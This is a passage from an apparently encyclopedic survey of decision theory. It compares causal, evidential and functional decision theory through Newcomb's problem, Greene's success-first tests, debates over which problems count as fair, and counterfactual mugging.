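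They concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice, but they doubt that such requirements are acceptable, partly because some problems would then have no permissible option. Their example is harder for evidentialists to explain away than the others because John, unlike Eva when she pays to avoid the light, isn't protecting himself from a bad choice later on.

### Painful consequences for both sides

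A theory can also look foolish when its followers do better on average. Elga (2020) makes this point in *Newcomb University*, a short play about a visitor, Neutra, and two professors. Causey, a causalist, keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets and getting painful shocks. Each outlet scans the brains of people nearby to predict whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives a slightly worse shock to anyone who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it is harmless and plays a pleasant melody when touched. Touching is better either way. But the outlets are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody, while the students and cats who leave them alone don't get hurt.

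Evidentia, an evidentialist, wants to spare Neutra pain and prepares to fire a stun gun at her. The week before, a device predicted whether Evidentia would shoot. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra twenty shocks then. Evidentia expects Neutra's total to be one shock if she fires and twenty if she doesn't, so she concludes that kindness requires her to fire. Neutra remembers whether she received the twenty shocks, and knows that firing can only add another. She tries to say what happened, but Evidentia refuses to listen.

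On average, people in Neutra's position suffer far fewer shocks if their hosts follow EDT than if their hosts follow CDT, so Evidentia does well by that measure. Her choice looks cruel because the person she is trying to help has better evidence and begs her to stop. The device then turns out to have scanned Neutra instead, and Neutra must decide whether to shock Evidentia. Evidentia agrees that shocking her would be the kind thing to do, but hopes that Neutra won't, because from her own point of view it would only add to her pain.

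Neutra decides that both professors are irrational. They reply that their two situations have the same structure, so anyone who condemns one of them should approve of the other. Elga agrees, and concludes that our intuitions must be wrong about at least one of the cases. He thinks each side has to explain why the intuition against its theory is misleading. One possible explanation is that readers don't fully believe the story and suspect that the outlets are ordinary and the device is an ordinary smoke detector. If the professors took that suspicion seriously enough, their own theories would require them to stop.

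## Should the test compare acts or whole decision theories?

One-boxers and two-boxers usually differ in both their choice and the theory behind it, so a comparison of their winnings has to specify which difference it is testing. If we change only what a person chooses once the boxes' contents are fixed, she gains $1,000 by two-boxing. If we change the theory she followed before the prediction, she gains $799,000 on average by following one that recommends one-boxing. The philosopher Preston Greene argues that rationality depends on how well theories do, not how well individual acts do. Critics can reply that comparing theories this way only shows which one is worth having, and that such a theory may still recommend irrational acts.

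### Decision problems as experiments

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) compares decision theorists to pharmacists testing a medicine. A pharmacist varies the treatment and measures its effect on a disease, while controlling for everything else that might affect the disease. A decision theorist can likewise vary an act, or a decision theory, and work out how much of what the agent values results from it. The decision theorist uses thought experiments, so the results come from the description of the problem rather than from trials.

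Greene prefers the method of the economist Thomas Schelling, though decision theorists more often derive a theory from axioms that seem right. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails. Each person and a partner in another room would both win a prize if their answers matched. Standard game theory treats matching on heads and matching on tails as equivalent, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. Real players do much better because most of them say "heads". Schelling thought the most successful rule in such a game is a rational one, however people arrive at it.

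Success depends on the facts, though, while rationality depends on what the agent believes. If the agent's confidence in the predictor is misplaced, one-boxers may not do better at all. Greene has a three-step procedure to deal with this:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem needs.
2. Imagine a situation that matches those beliefs, so that her mistakes can't affect the results. If she is 90% confident that the predictor has foreseen her act, imagine a predictor who is right 90% of the time.
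3. Work out how well agents do on average in that situation if they choose different acts or follow different theories.

He also assumes that the agents have unlimited reasoning ability, and he excludes problems that reward or punish a theory by name. He points out that anyone who says one-boxers tend to be richer is already taking the second step, because Nozick's description of the agent's confidence implies nothing about actual payouts.

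### What should the experiment vary?

An experiment on acts starts when the agent can act. By then she can't influence the contents of the boxes, so the experimenter holds them fixed. Each agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than she would have by taking one, whether or not she can see the money.

An experiment on theories starts earlier than an experiment on acts, when the agent can adopt a theory. If the prediction comes after that, her theory can influence it, so the experimenter lets the box contents vary. Followers of a theory that recommends one-boxing then do far better on average in Newcomb's problem. They also do far better in the transparent version, because people who would take only a full box and leave the $1,000 find the box full far more often.

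In the Smoking Lesion, varying the act and varying the theory give the same result. The agent believes that neither affects whether she has the lesion, so in the matching situation the same share of the population has it whatever theory people follow. Suppose half of them will get cancer. Followers of a theory that recommends smoking then average $501,000, and followers of one that recommends abstaining average $500,000. Greene thinks this explains why smoking is rational, whereas other approaches rely on the intuition that it is.

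He also describes an experiment that would suit evidentialists. It varies the act but holds fixed only what the act gives no evidence about, so it measures a correlation instead of an effect. The results are as follows:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, box full | Smoking Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act can't influence | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
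| The act | Whatever the act is no evidence about | One box | Both boxes | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works |
| The theory | Whatever the theory can't influence | One box | One box | Smoke |

These rows match the advice of CDT, EDT and FDT. Greene concludes that one-boxing doesn't require an evidential notion of expected utility, because someone who cares only about causes can recommend it by studying the effects of theories. But because the rows match the theories' advice, choosing an experiment for these three problems amounts to choosing a theory, so the experiments can't settle the dispute without an independent reason to run one rather than another.

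One of Ahmed's examples may provide a reason to compare whole theories. In his version of Death in Damascus, the agent can pay $1 to let a coin choose her city, and Death can't predict the coin. About half of the people who pay survive, while nearly all the others die, so an experiment on theories favors paying. Greene doubts that an experiment on acts does, because going to Aleppo after a coin toss has the same effects as going there without one, apart from the lost dollar. If it seems obvious that the agent should pay, the example counts against holding Death's location fixed. It doesn't favor Greene over evidentialists, though, because they would also pay.

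### Should rationality ever be a hindrance?

Greene's main reason for testing theories is that rationality shouldn't prevent people from getting what they want, though weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can. He thinks that among people who don't differ in abilities, beliefs or luck, those who tend to do best are the most rational.

Causalists often say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene objects that it rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whether or not one-boxing is irrational. He thinks causalists should accept that rational people sometimes end up worse off.

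Another causalist defence attributes the bad results to the agent's inability to commit herself. Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that it doesn't count against a decision rule if following it is disastrous only for agents who can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham found that this claim has surprising implications for other debates and suggested rejecting it. Greene adopts Meacham's point that an agent who can bind herself has an extra option, so she faces a different problem. The agent's success in that problem doesn't excuse a theory's results when the option is missing.

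Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that similar problems are common even without a machine that predicts choices, and gives an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveler whose car has broken down in the desert promises a passing driver a reward for taking him home. Once he is home, he has nothing to gain by paying. Suppose the reward is $1,000, a rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveler, and the driver takes only people he predicts will pay, with 90% reliability. Travelers who would pay average 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and those who wouldn't average 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

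This case has the same structure as the transparent version, because the traveler already knows that the driver has rescued him when he decides whether to pay. Under both CDT and EDT, he should not pay. Parfit describes him as unable to lie, but Greene argues that the case depends on whether the driver can predict his behavior. A driver who could see that he intended to pay would still leave him behind if she expected him to change his mind. Greene finds the same structure wherever people's prospects depend on forecasts of their conduct, as with parole or tenure. In many such cases, however, misbehaving later would also cause them harm, so they have a reason to behave well even under CDT.

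### Earlier theories that aim at success

Greene sets two basic tests for a theory that aims at success. It should recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the Smoking Lesion. He examines three existing theories and isn't fully satisfied with any of them.

David Gauthier's *constrained maximization* (1986) was originally a theory about cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each person would do best by breaking an agreement to cooperate. Gauthier argued that if others can tell whether you are disposed to keep such agreements, they will exclude you from them unless you are. A constrained maximizer therefore keeps mutually beneficial agreements, and otherwise does whatever maximizes her utility. Gauthier also extended the idea to decisions in general. In Greene's restatement, an agent should do A now if the best plan at some earlier time included doing A now. The rule doesn't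 specify the earlier time, so in Newcomb's problem it supports one-boxing if that time is before the prediction and two-boxing if it is after.

In Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* (1990), the relevant time is when the agent actually resolves to follow a plan. If she hears about the predictor in advance, she can resolve to one-box and then act on her resolution. In the usual story, though, she learns about the prediction only when somebody offers her the boxes, so she has made no resolution and, on McClennen's theory, should take both.

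Under Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* (2010), the agent follows the plan that she would have chosen with her initial credences, before she had any evidence, even if she never actually resolved to follow it. Greene argues that the theory can recommend smoking only if it evaluates plans by their effects. But the effects of a plan to one-box depend on whether the prediction has already been made, and an agent without any evidence doesn't know the date.

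Suppose her initial credence that the prediction is still to come is p. With a 90% reliable predictor, planning to one-box gains her p × $800,000 on average and costs her $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 1/800. Greene doubts that p has a definite value. Even if it does, p could be below 1/800 if the prediction is made early enough. The theory would then recommend two-boxing, although people who followed a one-boxing theory would still be richer.

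In his dissertation, Greene proposed a theory called "inceptive maximization", which recommends following the plan that was best at the beginning. In the later paper, he suggests that FDT might solve the problem about dates, because it is defined by what follows from the output of the agent's decision procedure and doesn't refer to time or causation. He leaves the question of whether FDT succeeds to further experiments.

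### Predictions older than the agent

Greene's own test also depends on when the prediction is made. Suppose the predictor studied the agent's parents and filled the boxes before she was born, but is still right 90% of the time. One-boxers are as rich as before, but no theory she adopts can have influenced the prediction. Greene says comparing people's winnings here doesn't test their decision theories. It may test the "agent generator", meaning whatever produced them, but that has no bearing on whether they choose rationally.

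If we vary her theory anyway and hold fixed everything it can't influence, the theory that recommends two-boxing earns $1,000 more. Greene's argument for one-boxing therefore works if the prediction came after she could adopt a theory, but not if it came a generation earlier, even though the prizes and the predictor's reliability are the same. Someone convinced by the argument from riches may wonder why the date should matter, since one-boxers are equally rich in both cases. FDT, by contrast, would recommend one-boxing in both, provided the predictor worked out how she would reason.

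Greene can't easily drop the restriction. In the Smoking Lesion, abstainers are healthier on average, but he discounts this because neither their acts nor their theories prevented the lesion. If he counted a correlation elsewhere that the agent's theory can't influence, he would need a reason not to count this one.

A causalist can also make the point about timing with an ordinary Newcomb problem. An adult who has followed a one-boxing theory all her life can reconsider it in front of the boxes. If the experiment starts then, adopting a new theory won't change what is in the opaque box, and a two-boxing theory does better by $1,000. Greene starts the experiment early enough to include all the effects of having a theory. This is reasonable if we want to know which theory to teach a child, but the adult in front of the boxes wants to know what to do now.

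### Can a good disposition lead to irrational acts?

Spencer, in his review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the collection that contains Greene's paper, notes that an agent who leaves the $1,000 beside a full transparent box chooses an option she knows is worse. Gallow, reviewing the same book in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, reports that Greene would give up the $1,000 even if he could see that he hadn't received the million.

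This follows from how Greene sets up the transparent version. The predictor forecasts what the agent will do after she learns whether the million is there. If she would leave the $1,000 only on seeing the million, either forecast would come true, so a reliable predictor might just as easily leave the box empty. The million is likely only if she would leave the $1,000 whatever she saw. If the predictor then wrongly leaves the box empty, she knowingly gives up $1,000 for nothing.

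Parfit (2001) argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Two people who can't deceive each other are on a desert island. One has a bomb and hopes to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set it off. The other protects herself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the person with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. If acts are rational whenever they result from a worthwhile disposition, she should refuse, even though she will die.

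Gauthier at first accepted such conclusions. He later said it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. Parfit answers by supposing that the disposition saved her life some time ago and that a rescue party has just landed. Acting on the disposition now would be absurd, even though acquiring it was still good for her overall.

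Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be good for her when she acts on it. She could then hand over the coconut, but he would lose his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate agreements, but not when they could secretly break one. One-boxing has the same problem, because being disposed to one-box helps the agent when the predictor examines her but costs her $1,000 when she chooses.

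Greene discusses another proposal, from Gauthier in 1993, on which it is rational to follow a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. This rule would not require her to die over a coconut, but it would still require her to keep a promise that had brought her a larger benefit. Greene objects that the rule does badly in problems that involve threats. By Greene's standard, the most successful theory may tell her to keep the coconut, if ignoring every threat makes lapses like this one rare enough.

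Parfit has a more general objection, which he credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier originally argued that agents who want to maximize their utility should adopt his theory in place of the standard one, which requires each act to maximize utility. But if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which theory we should adopt according to it.

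Darwall (1986) gives the best reply in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*. He thinks that instead of starting from the standard theory, Gauthier's argument can start from an account of a fully rational person, whose dispositions serve her at least as well as any others would. An act is then rational if it accords with the principles that such a person would follow. There is no separate standard for acts, so an act can't be irrational if those principles require it.

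This reply also deals with an example that Parfit takes from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats won't work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts surely wasn't. On Darwall's reading, Gauthier can agree, because the drugged man isn't following any principle. Gauthier himself called the drugged acts rational, which Parfit finds hard to believe. But "ignore all threats" is a principle, so someone who accepts the reply still has to say that dying over a coconut can be rational.

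Darwall finds a tension in Gauthier's position. Gauthier holds that a disposition is rational because it serves the agent's ends. Darwall asks why serving the agent's ends isn't also enough to make an act rational. Gauthier could describe the rational person without mentioning success, as Kant described a morally good person, but then success would no longer be the test. Greene faces the same question, because taking the extra $1,000 also serves the agent's ends.

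Greene answers that rationality shouldn't be a hindrance, but Parfit rejects this answer when Gauthier gives it. Parfit says that if someone rewarded crazy reasoning, the reasoning would still be crazy, and we should expect that irrational choices can sometimes be rewarded too. Greene's case is different because a reward for crazy reasoning goes only to people who reason badly, whereas the predictor rewards anyone who would leave the $1,000, whatever their reasons. So one-boxers needn't be irrational to get rich, but Greene still has to explain why an agent who can already see what is in the box should care how well her theory does on average.

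## Which problems may count in the comparison?

Anyone can make a decision theory win by choosing the right problems. Suppose a demon pays $1,000,000 to everyone who follows CDT and nothing to anyone else. CDT's followers end up richest, but that isn't evidence that they choose well. People who judge theories by results therefore need a way to exclude such problems. They usually propose counting only "fair" problems, in which payoffs depend on what people do or would do, not on which theory leads them to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on every fair problem they know of. Critics object that this idea of fairness is tailored to FDT, and that FDT's followers still do worse in some problems that seem fair.

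### Paying for acts and paying for theories

Yudkowsky and Soares use "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, to illustrate why the comparison should not count every problem. The rule usually gives terrible advice, but its followers do well if a reliable predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else.

The filter has several versions. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, an earlier account of the ideas behind FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) discusses "decision-determined" problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides or would decide, but not on how she reaches the decision.

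Yudkowsky and Soares later called a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior "in the dilemma at hand". This definition, which they describe as informal, excludes problems in which agents are paid for following a particular theory. It also excludes problems in which agents are paid for their behavior in some other problem. For example, a mind reader might give a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem.

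In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes slightly different wording from a draft he refereed for a journal, which let the outcome depend on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". The word "counterfactual" matters for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent who sees an empty box gets little because of what the predictor thought she would do if she saw a full one.

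Greene calls a problem "theory-extensional" if the conditions for reward and punishment don't essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. A problem in which a demon kills followers of CDT fails this test. The deaths don't count against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. Greene's test is more permissive than the one Yudkowsky and Soares use. It allows the problem in which the mind reader pays people for what they would do in Newcomb's problem, since the payment depends on their behavior and not on their theory.

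### Does Newcomb's problem pass?

Proponents of these filters say that Newcomb's problem passes all of them, because the predictor responds to the choice it expects and not to the theory behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can choose what they do even if they can't choose their decision procedure.

Causalists can answer that the predictor still rewards a disposition. Yudkowsky reports that they compare the predictor to a being that pays people to believe the sky is green, a belief that would be worth having but still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think this begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational. They accept "the problem rewards irrationality" as an explanation only if there is separate evidence against the winning theory, as there is against alphabetical decision theory.

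Schwarz gives a version of the causalist objection that avoids this reply. He says causalists will deny that the outcome depends *only* on the agent's behavior, because it also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control when she chooses. His version assumes that a fair problem must hold fixed whatever the agent can't causally influence, but it doesn't assume that one-boxing is irrational.

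The word "depends" can refer to causation or to evidence, as can "making a difference" in Bales's condition for a fair comparison. If it refers to evidence, Newcomb's problem qualifies, but Schwarz expects EDT to do better than FDT in many of the qualifying problems. FDT does better if the outcome can also depend on the agent's behavior through a forecast of her decision procedure. Schwarz thinks there may be a reading on which FDT does best in many "fair" problems, but he calls that reading "tailored to FDT".

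He has a point. Suppose that an agent's average payoff depends only on her policy π, so that we can write it as f(π). No agent can average more than the largest value of f(π). Under the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she chooses the policy with that value. If she works out f correctly, no rival can beat her, so FDT's success on such problems is close to a matter of definition. Stating one rule that finds the best policy in all of them is still an achievement, but a causalist has no reason to accept that only these problems count.

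### The claim that FDT outperforms its rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT in the Smoking Lesion, and more than both in Parfit's case of the stranded traveler. They know of no fair problem in which it systematically earns less than a rival. But they say only that there may be a theory that does at least as well as all others in fair problems, if someone can make fairness precise. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every problem that his conditions allow.

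The Smoking Lesion is an odd item on this list. Whether the agent gets cancer depends on the lesion and not on her behavior, so the problem isn't fair on a strict reading of the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably mean that, apart from the agents' behavior, nothing relevant should differ on average between followers of different theories. The lesion meets this condition and counts as luck, since it is equally common among them. The contents of the opaque box do differ between the groups, so the box meets the condition only if we treat its contents as a result of the agents' behavior.

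Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case that makes EDT look much worse than the Smoking Lesion does. An artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay if asked. He then asks the agent for $100 million if either there is no scandal and it would pay, or there is a scandal and it wouldn't. He explains all this in his message but doesn't reveal which of the two cases is true.

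If the agent follows EDT, it pays. Paying would show that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Since the researcher can foresee this, he asks for the money whenever there is no scandal. The average losses are:

- An agent that would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- An agent that would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

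The researcher responds only to what the agent would do, so the case seems fair. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay. An evidentialist can give the usual reply that we should compare only agents with the same evidence, and that among those who receive the message, the ones who pay lose less. Restricting which problems count doesn't rule out this reply.

### Problems that contain a copy of somebody else

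Yudkowsky and Soares mention an obstacle to making their definition precise. A game could contain a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona would always lose, while followers of CDT and EDT might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this game unfair to Fiona, even though it punishes people only for what they do and applies the same rule to everyone. They would compare her result with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a game that contains a copy of Carl. They admit they don't know how to make such substitutions in a principled and general way.

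This matters for Schwarz's main counterexample, Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Schwarz gives no numbers, only this ranking of the outcomes:

1. He exists and has no child.
2. He exists, has a child and is miserable.
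3. He never exists.

CDT recommends not having a child, since nothing the man does now can affect his own birth. Under FDT, he should consider what would have happened if FDT recommended against having children. His father would probably have followed that advice, and the man would probably not exist. So FDT recommends having the child, and Schwarz concludes that people who follow FDT have much worse lives in this case than people who follow CDT.

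Some commenters on Schwarz's post thought the story was incoherent, because if the man's father was in the same position, so was his grandfather, and so on back through every generation. One commenter, James, argued that the father's choice must have been different, because the father's own existence didn't depend on it in the same way, so the two decisions would not be linked. Schwarz replied that the man only has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice, which involves no contradiction. He said he was willing to be corrected, but wanted to see a proper application of FDT. Since FDT has no general method for deciding such questions, neither side can settle this by calculation.

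Another commenter objected that the problem changes depending on which theory the person facing it follows. A follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while a follower of FDT chooses between a miserable life and no life at all. On this view, CDT's followers do better because they get an easier problem.

Defenders of FDT have suggested a fairer version in which the father follows whatever theory his son follows. A father who follows CDT usually stays childless, so few sons who follow CDT are born. Those few still have better lives than sons who follow FDT. FDT therefore does better than CDT only if the average includes people who were never born.

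A commenter called D proposed a second example, which Schwarz restated. It uses money, which makes it easier to score. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back, and Fred is free to refuse. She convinces him that before paying she worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday. If it had recommended keeping the money, she would have paid only $10. FDT recommends giving back the $9, because this corresponds to ending up with $11 instead of $10. CDT recommends keeping the $20.

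D thinks that Alice is fair by any normal definition, because her behavior doesn't depend on which theory Fred follows. Yudkowsky and Soares could treat the case like the game with Fiona's copy, and have Alice consult Fred's own theory instead of FDT. This reverses the result:

| | Alice consults FDT | Alice consults Fred's own theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fred follows FDT | $11 | $11 |
| Fred follows CDT | $20 | $10 |

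In the original version, everyone gets the larger payment because of what FDT recommends, but only FDT's followers give any of it back. A defender of FDT can reasonably call this free riding. But the case is still fair under the definition, which was supposed to exclude problems that single out a theory's followers, because Alice treats everyone alike. To exclude her, the definition would have to let a problem contain a copy of the agent's own decision procedure but not a copy of someone else's. Procreation would then be excluded for the same reason.

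A theory's reputation can also affect its followers' payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Slepnev in which a human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent follows an updateless theory closely related to FDT and can simulate the human perfectly. The human has heard that such agents are powerful predictors, so he writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so and earns $1. If the human had expected an opponent who always writes 5, his best reply would have been 5, and the opponent would have earned $5. The payoffs depend only on the two numbers, but the human chose his because of what he had heard about the agent's theory. It isn't obvious whether his choice counts as a response to a forecast of behavior,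 which the filter allows, or as a penalty for following a theory, which it doesn't.

### When does a cause become a forecast?

FDT's defenders also need to distinguish predictors from things like the lesion that only correlate with what people do. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no sharp line between them. Suppose some physical process makes people likely to one-box and also puts the million in the box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Suppose instead that somebody looks at the process, sees that it will make a person one-box, and so puts in the million. FDT's defenders will presumably then recommend one-boxing. But the observer could be very unsophisticated, or only half understand what he is doing, and somewhere between the bare process and the competent observer FDT's advice has to change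 abruptly.

The filter has the same difficulty. The payoff depends on a cause of the agent's behavior at one end of the series and on a forecast of that behavior at the other. If a problem is fair only when the payoff depends on a forecast, a tiny difference in what the observer understands could determine whether the problem counts. Defenders of FDT could treat some problems as partly fair, but they would then need to say how much weight those problems get.

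MacAskill agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that achieving utility matters, but finds their criterion ambiguous because he can't tell whether they are evaluating acts, agents, decision procedures or those procedures' outputs. He compares this with ethics, where a rule-consequentialist judges sets of rules by their consequences but judges acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so the right act needn't have the best consequences. Filtering the problems can't resolve this ambiguity, because Greene's tests of acts and of theories already give different results for Newcomb's problem. MacAskill's own counterexample, Bomb, in which FDT recommends that an agent take a box she knows will kill her, also involves a predictor who responds only to what the agent would do.

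### Are the theories facing the same problem?

A more radical objection is that CDT and FDT can't be compared on the same problem, because they disagree about what an agent is. One critic of FDT develops it using the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against someone who reasons exactly as she does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
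|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The twins are in separate rooms and can't influence each other. As in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between similar partners, CDT recommends defecting and EDT recommends cooperating. FDT also recommends cooperating, because the same reasoning will produce both twins' choices. Twins who follow CDT therefore get $1,000 each, and twins who follow FDT get $1,000,000 each.

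Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a success for FDT over CDT. The critic responds that FDT does better only because it counts agents differently. If an agent is a particular person, the game has two agents and four possible outcomes, but if an agent is an algorithm, the same agent is in both rooms and the twins can only both cooperate or both defect. The theories' scores therefore come from two different games. FDT is also updateless, but that makes no difference here because neither twin observes anything before choosing. The critic compares the theories to two utilitarians who disagree only about which beings are conscious. The two will often recommend different acts, but that is not evidence about whether utilitarianism is right.

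The critic invents "genetic decision theory", which treats people with the same genes as a single agent, to show that a good score can't justify a view of what agents are. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, this theory recommends cooperating, since the twins do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It therefore "outperforms" CDT, which recommends defecting, but nobody would conclude that an agent is a set of genes. The critic recommends deciding what an agent is on other grounds before comparing theories.

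This would also change the result in the Smoking Lesion. If agents are algorithms and an agent smokes because EDT tells her to, she is unlike the people in the statistics, who smoked because of the lesion. Her smoking is therefore no longer evidence of cancer, so EDT permits it and FDT has no advantage.

Several readers replied that performance can reveal a bad theory of agents. One described a game between two people with the same genes, only one of whom follows genetic decision theory. She would cooperate and the other player would defect, leaving her with nothing. Another pointed out that identical twins often make different choices, so treating them as one agent is a mistake. He thought CDT makes the opposite mistake in Newcomb's problem by overlooking the copy of the agent in the predictor's mind. A third suggested a tournament between all the theories, but the result would depend on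 the mix of problems, as it does in Topper's simulations.

The critic agreed that genetic decision theory is mistaken, but said this is because it makes false predictions, not because it earns less. A follower of CDT needn't make any false prediction. She can know that there is a copy of her in the predictor's mind, or that her twin will do whatever she does, and still disregard this because she can't influence the copy or the twin.

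This answers the readers' charge that CDT rests on a factual error, but it doesn't show that the scores are incomparable. The theories agree about who is in each room and how much money each person takes home. They disagree about how much of it to credit to the agent's choice. If she alone switched from defecting to cooperating, she would lose $1,000. She gains $999,000 only if her twin switches too. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about programming. Someone who can change an agent's code after it has been copied should make it defect, whereas someone who writes the code before the copying should make it cooperate. Both programmers can agree on every payoff in the table, but the earlier one controls both players and the later one controls only one.

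## Should payoffs in worlds the agent is not in count?

An agent who sees a coin land tails knows that she isn't in a world where it landed heads. Under CDT and EDT, what she would have received after heads no longer affects what she should do. Under an updateless theory, that payoff still counts and can outweigh a certain loss in the world she is in. Supporters of updateless choice argue that agents who choose this way do better on average. Critics reply that this average includes payoffs the agent knows she will never get, so the argument can persuade only people who already think those payoffs count.

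### Two kinds of counterfactual world

Every decision theory compares an agent's act with acts she could have performed instead, so every theory involves worlds that aren't actual. The theories differ in what else they allow to vary in those worlds.

CDT varies the act and keeps the state the same, so if Casey takes both boxes and finds only $1,000, she says that taking only one would have left her with nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares find this odd when the predictor is perfect, because Casey is imagining a world in which a perfect predictor made a mistake. She can reply that she is only describing what taking one box would have caused.

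Updateless theories also count payoffs in worlds where the agent would have observed something else. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an updateless agent who sees a full box still considers how her policy would have done if the box had been empty.

When Casey chose, she couldn't see inside the opaque box, so CDT counted both the full and the empty state. But if an agent can see that the box is full, her evidence has ruled out the worlds where it is empty, and only an updateless theory still counts the payoffs in those worlds.

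An objection to counting "worlds the agent is not in" must therefore be limited to worlds the agent's evidence rules out, or it would apply to CDT too. This objection doesn't undermine the evidentialist's case for one-boxing in the original problem, because the one-boxers' average of $900,000 covers only worlds that fit what the agent can see.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

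| | After heads | After tails | Average over both | Average over tails worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Agent who would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The predictor needn't be perfect. If it is right 90% of the time, people who would pay get an average of 0.5 × 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,450, and people who would refuse get an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $500. Paying has the higher average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

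Nesov excludes the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again. She hears about the deal only after the toss, so she couldn't have signed a contract beforehand that would fine her for refusing. He also assumes the coin toss was deterministic, so she can't justify paying as a benefit to versions of herself in other quantum branches.

CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. CDT would also recommend paying, as an ordinary investment, if Omega came back regularly and rewarded people who had paid before.

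The case tests this question more cleanly than the transparent boxes or Parfit's stranded traveler. A traveler who pays his rescuer is alive because he is someone who pays, and an agent who leaves the $1,000 beside a full box has a million dollars, probably because she is someone who leaves it. But an agent who pays when Omega's coin lands tails gets nothing in return, because her policy benefits her only in worlds she knows she is not in.

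One commenter on Nesov's post proposed a more familiar case. A lottery company comes to your door with the last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob spends $100 of his own money on a ticket for you, and it loses. Several readers thought you should pay him back. But you might do so to preserve the friendship, or because you want similar favors in future. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize if he had expected you not to repay him. The example shows that people sometimes pay for chances that didn't work out, but not that they do so for the sake of a world they know they are not in.

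### Scoring a whole policy

Meacham's cohesive decision theory turns updateless choice into a formula. He considers strategies that assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem includes her credences and utilities at the time. If CS is such a strategy and w₁ to wₙ are the possible worlds, its "cohesive expected utility" is:

> CoEU(CS) = ic(w₁ : CS) × iu(w₁) + … + ic(wₙ : CS) × iu(wₙ)

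Here iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for world w, and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows CS. This credence is her credence in w given CS in the evidential version of the theory, and reflects what following CS would bring about in the causal version. She should do whatever the highest-scoring strategy recommends for the problem she faces.

Suppose the agent initially has credence q that Omega will offer her the deal. Worlds without the deal contribute the same amount to both strategies, so paying scores q × $4,950 more than refusing. The formula does not change when she later learns that the coin landed tails.

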